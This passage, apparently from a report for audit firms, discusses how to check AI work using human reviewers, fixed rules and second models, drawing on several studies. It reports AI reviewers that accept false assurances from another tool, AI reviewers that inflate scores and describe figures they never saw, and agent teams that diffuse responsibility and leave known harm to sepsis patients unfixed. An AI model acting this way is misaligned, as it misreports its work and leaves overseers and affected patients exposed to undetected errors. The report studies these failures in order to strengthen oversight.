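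The finding on major errors is less solid than the averages suggest. The organisers already knew of some errors in the articles, and AI-assisted teams missed only about 4 percentage points more of these than human-only teams did. That difference could easily be due to chance. Teams also got no reward for finding errors, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people working without AI may have felt more responsible for the result and tried harder. Human-only teams also did poorly. The average team across all three arrangements missed about 85% of the known errors.

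The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024. Current models are far more capable, and the AI-led teams had an artificial handicap, because nobody could look at a file when ChatGPT got stuck. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as probably a lower bound, and it is weak evidence of how often AI could reproduce the results now. It's harder to guess how AI-assisted teams would do with current models. A better model would find more errors, but its users might look less hard for the ones it missed.

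### When the pair beats its better member

The firm should ask whether reviewers improve on the AI's work, even if they do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined.

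People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, one AI helped people spot fake hotel reviews and another helped them identify birds. Both AIs were 73% accurate.

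| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. If so, reviewers who improve results now could make them worse as the tools get better. An auditor who improves the output of a mediocre contract tool may worsen the output of a better one, even if the auditor still reads contracts just as well.

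Those experiments mostly used older systems that classified things. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

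This benchmark is demanding because a firm can choose the better of the person and the tool only if it has measured both, and most firms haven't. The average also includes some clear successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm recommended how much stock to order, an LLM worked from that recommendation, and people then made the decision. They did about 10% better than people with only the algorithm or the LLM with only the algorithm, whichever did better.

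Dividing the work seems to help. In the newer meta-analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the finding is worth testing but doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes from the older evidence that where the AI is already stronger on decisions that someone can check, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless somebody deliberately designed the collaboration.

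A firm can start by asking what the reviewer has that the tool lacks. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes earlier work on possible sources of advantage, including different information and objectives. The auditor in the bad-debt example knew that a retailer was closing shops, information the tool didn't have. A reviewer who has the same PDF as the tool, and less time to read it, has no such advantage.

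### Fixed rules and second models

Some checks don't need a person. A fixed rule is ordinary software that tests output against a stated condition, such as whether the debts in a schedule add up to the total. It gives the same answer every time, but it checks only what somebody thought to specify. For example, a rule can confirm that £27 million divided by £10 million is 2.7 without detecting that the £27 million leaves out leases.

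A second AI model can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a clause supports the sentence that cites it. The FRC notes that a different model may have different capabilities and biases, so it can find problems that the first one missed. Even the same model can do a useful review if its instructions give it different priorities. The system can then use the review to rewrite the draft, reject it or send it to a person.

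The best checker depends on the question:

| Question | Who or what should check first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the debt limit the same on every page? | Fixed rule | The tool can put the limit in a labelled field, and software can compare the fields |
| Does clause 8 support this sentence? | Second AI, with a person checking a sample | The answer depends on meaning, but the source is short |
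| Did the summary leave out a lawsuit? | Second AI that reads the minutes before it sees the summary, then a person | The checker needs its own list of what matters |
| Has the bank set aside enough for bad loans? | A person | The answer depends on a judgement about the future |

The newer meta-analysis is an example of one AI checking another. OpenAI models screened the papers, read them and extracted the statistics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made from the full text. The full-text disagreements were all over papers it couldn't access. It found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

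That is impressive, and a better guide to current models than ChatGPT's results from 2024. But even if the checker never misses an error, a clean sample of 30 is consistent with errors in up to about 9.5% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues add that models from different companies may make similar mistakes. They describe their own checks, which covered equally small samples, as a sanity check.

### When both checkers miss the same errors

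Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. In practice the misses will probably overlap, because some errors are hard for everyone. When both checkers have the same miss rate, the share of errors that gets past both is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 20% and r at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

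| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column matters most when buying a second checker. Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20. An independent second checker catches 16 of those, but one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's catches only 8. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the correlated checker catches 80% of all errors.

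A weaker checker can therefore be a better choice. One that misses 30% of errors, but independently of the first model, would leave only 6% undetected. This is a reason to use fixed rules, which are likely to miss different errors from an LLM. It is also a reason to have the second model search the client's documents itself. Otherwise, even models from different companies may both rely on the same outdated loan agreement.

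People can also miss the same errors that a machine misses. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives formal limits on what a human-AI pair can achieve, which depend partly on the correlation between human and machine errors. Reviewers may be less careful if they know that an AI has already checked the lease, so the firm should show them the AI's result only after they have given their own.

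A firm can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 200 seeded errors, separately. If each misses 40 and their misses are independent, about 8 errors will get past both. If 24 get past both, the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

Adding a checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of 900 correct outputs, one checker raises 45 false alarms, and two independent checkers wrongly flag about 88 outputs between them. If the firm acted only when both checkers flagged an output, false alarms would fall to about two, but 36% of errors would get through, more than with one checker.

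### How AI reviewers fail

Recent experiments suggest some of the mistakes AI reviewers make. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested LLMs that audit computer code for security flaws. They gave the models notes from another program that analyses code, after making some of the notes false. False assurances reported that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms reported that an existing check was missing. The study tested models from four companies on 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions.

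False assurances that a check was present reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about missing checks never significantly reduced accuracy. The models tended to look for a check that was reported missing and find it, but they often didn't look for one that was reported present.

In an audit, an AI reviewer may accept a note from the first tool such as "all contracts reconciled to the ledger" and concentrate on the items that tool flagged. It could then miss a serious misstatement in an area where the tool reported no problem.

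Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes were wrong. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

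A small preliminary test by Liu and Gao is also relevant to auditors, who use many checklists. A model judged 10 of 30 code pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, the model got only five or six right, because finishing the list made it more willing to call the code safe.

AI reviewers can also be too generous. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When given only the text, the models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2 on average. They found 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the numbers and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

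Alharbi used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, older models that were well behind the best in 2026, so these catch rates are a poor guide to current tools, though the pattern of errors may still apply. Working from the text, Pixtral found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%, so two models that both seem able to review documents can differ widely on one kind of mistake. Adding an AI "editor" to judge the reviews also brought no improvement, as it agreed with the conference's decisions exactly as often as a simple rule that accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more.

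Adding agents can make results worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

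With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a firm can't assume that a better model will make a better team, or that a team that does well on leases will do well on revenue.

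Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent worked on its own part, and the teams were less likely to test the whole system or to fix the harm when they noticed it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84% of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap in the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The study tested only Anthropic's models, and its score partly measures how cautious the agents chose to be. Still, an audit firm has a similar problem if one agent checks the lease summaries, another checks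 the ledger, and neither looks for leases missing from both. One agent should be responsible for checking the work as a whole, and a person should read its reports.

### Which human checks to reduce first

If a firm's other safeguards are strong enough to justify less human review, the obvious places to start are arithmetic, formatting and agreement between pages, because a fixed rule checks these better than a tired auditor does. The firm might then reduce review of facts that a tool copies from clean documents, such as the end date of a standard lease, once a second model has been shown to catch the tool's mistakes.

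People should keep reviewing estimates, decisions to dismiss a warning, and any item large enough for one mistake to be material. They should also keep looking for omissions until a firm has good evidence that its AI checkers find them. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the hypothetical firm would have tolerated fewer errors in testing if it hadn't required an auditor to read the minutes. A firm that removes a human check therefore needs to set a higher standard for the tool and can't rely on the old certification.

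A firm should test whether human review improves the results before cutting it. It can run the same outputs through three arrangements: the tool alone, the tool with its automated checks, and the tool with both automated checks and a human reviewer. Specialists then re-perform the work blind to establish which outputs were right. The difference in results between the last two arrangements is what the reviewer adds. Teams that try out a new tool alongside their usual procedures could supply much of this evidence while those procedures still protect the audit.

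Suppose the trial covers 1,000 routine lease summaries, and eight are still wrong after the automated checks. The reviewer corrects five of those but introduces errors into three that were right, so six are wrong at the end. At £40 each, the reviews cost £40,000. If an error costs £5,000, the five corrections save £25,000, which is less than the reviews cost even before subtracting the harm from the three new errors.

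Five corrections are too few to decide whether to stop the reviews. The reviewer's true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 11.7 corrections per 1,000 summaries, which would be worth between £8,000 and £58,000. If a trial of 4,000 summaries produced 20 corrections, the range would be about £61,000 to £154,000, below the cost of £160,000. The firm could then reasonably review only a random sample of that type of summary.

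The firm should repeat the trial when either model changes, even if both have improved. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, so 12% of errors get past both. The firm replaces them with newer models from a single company, which miss only 15% each. If the correlation rises to 0.75, about 12% still get past both.
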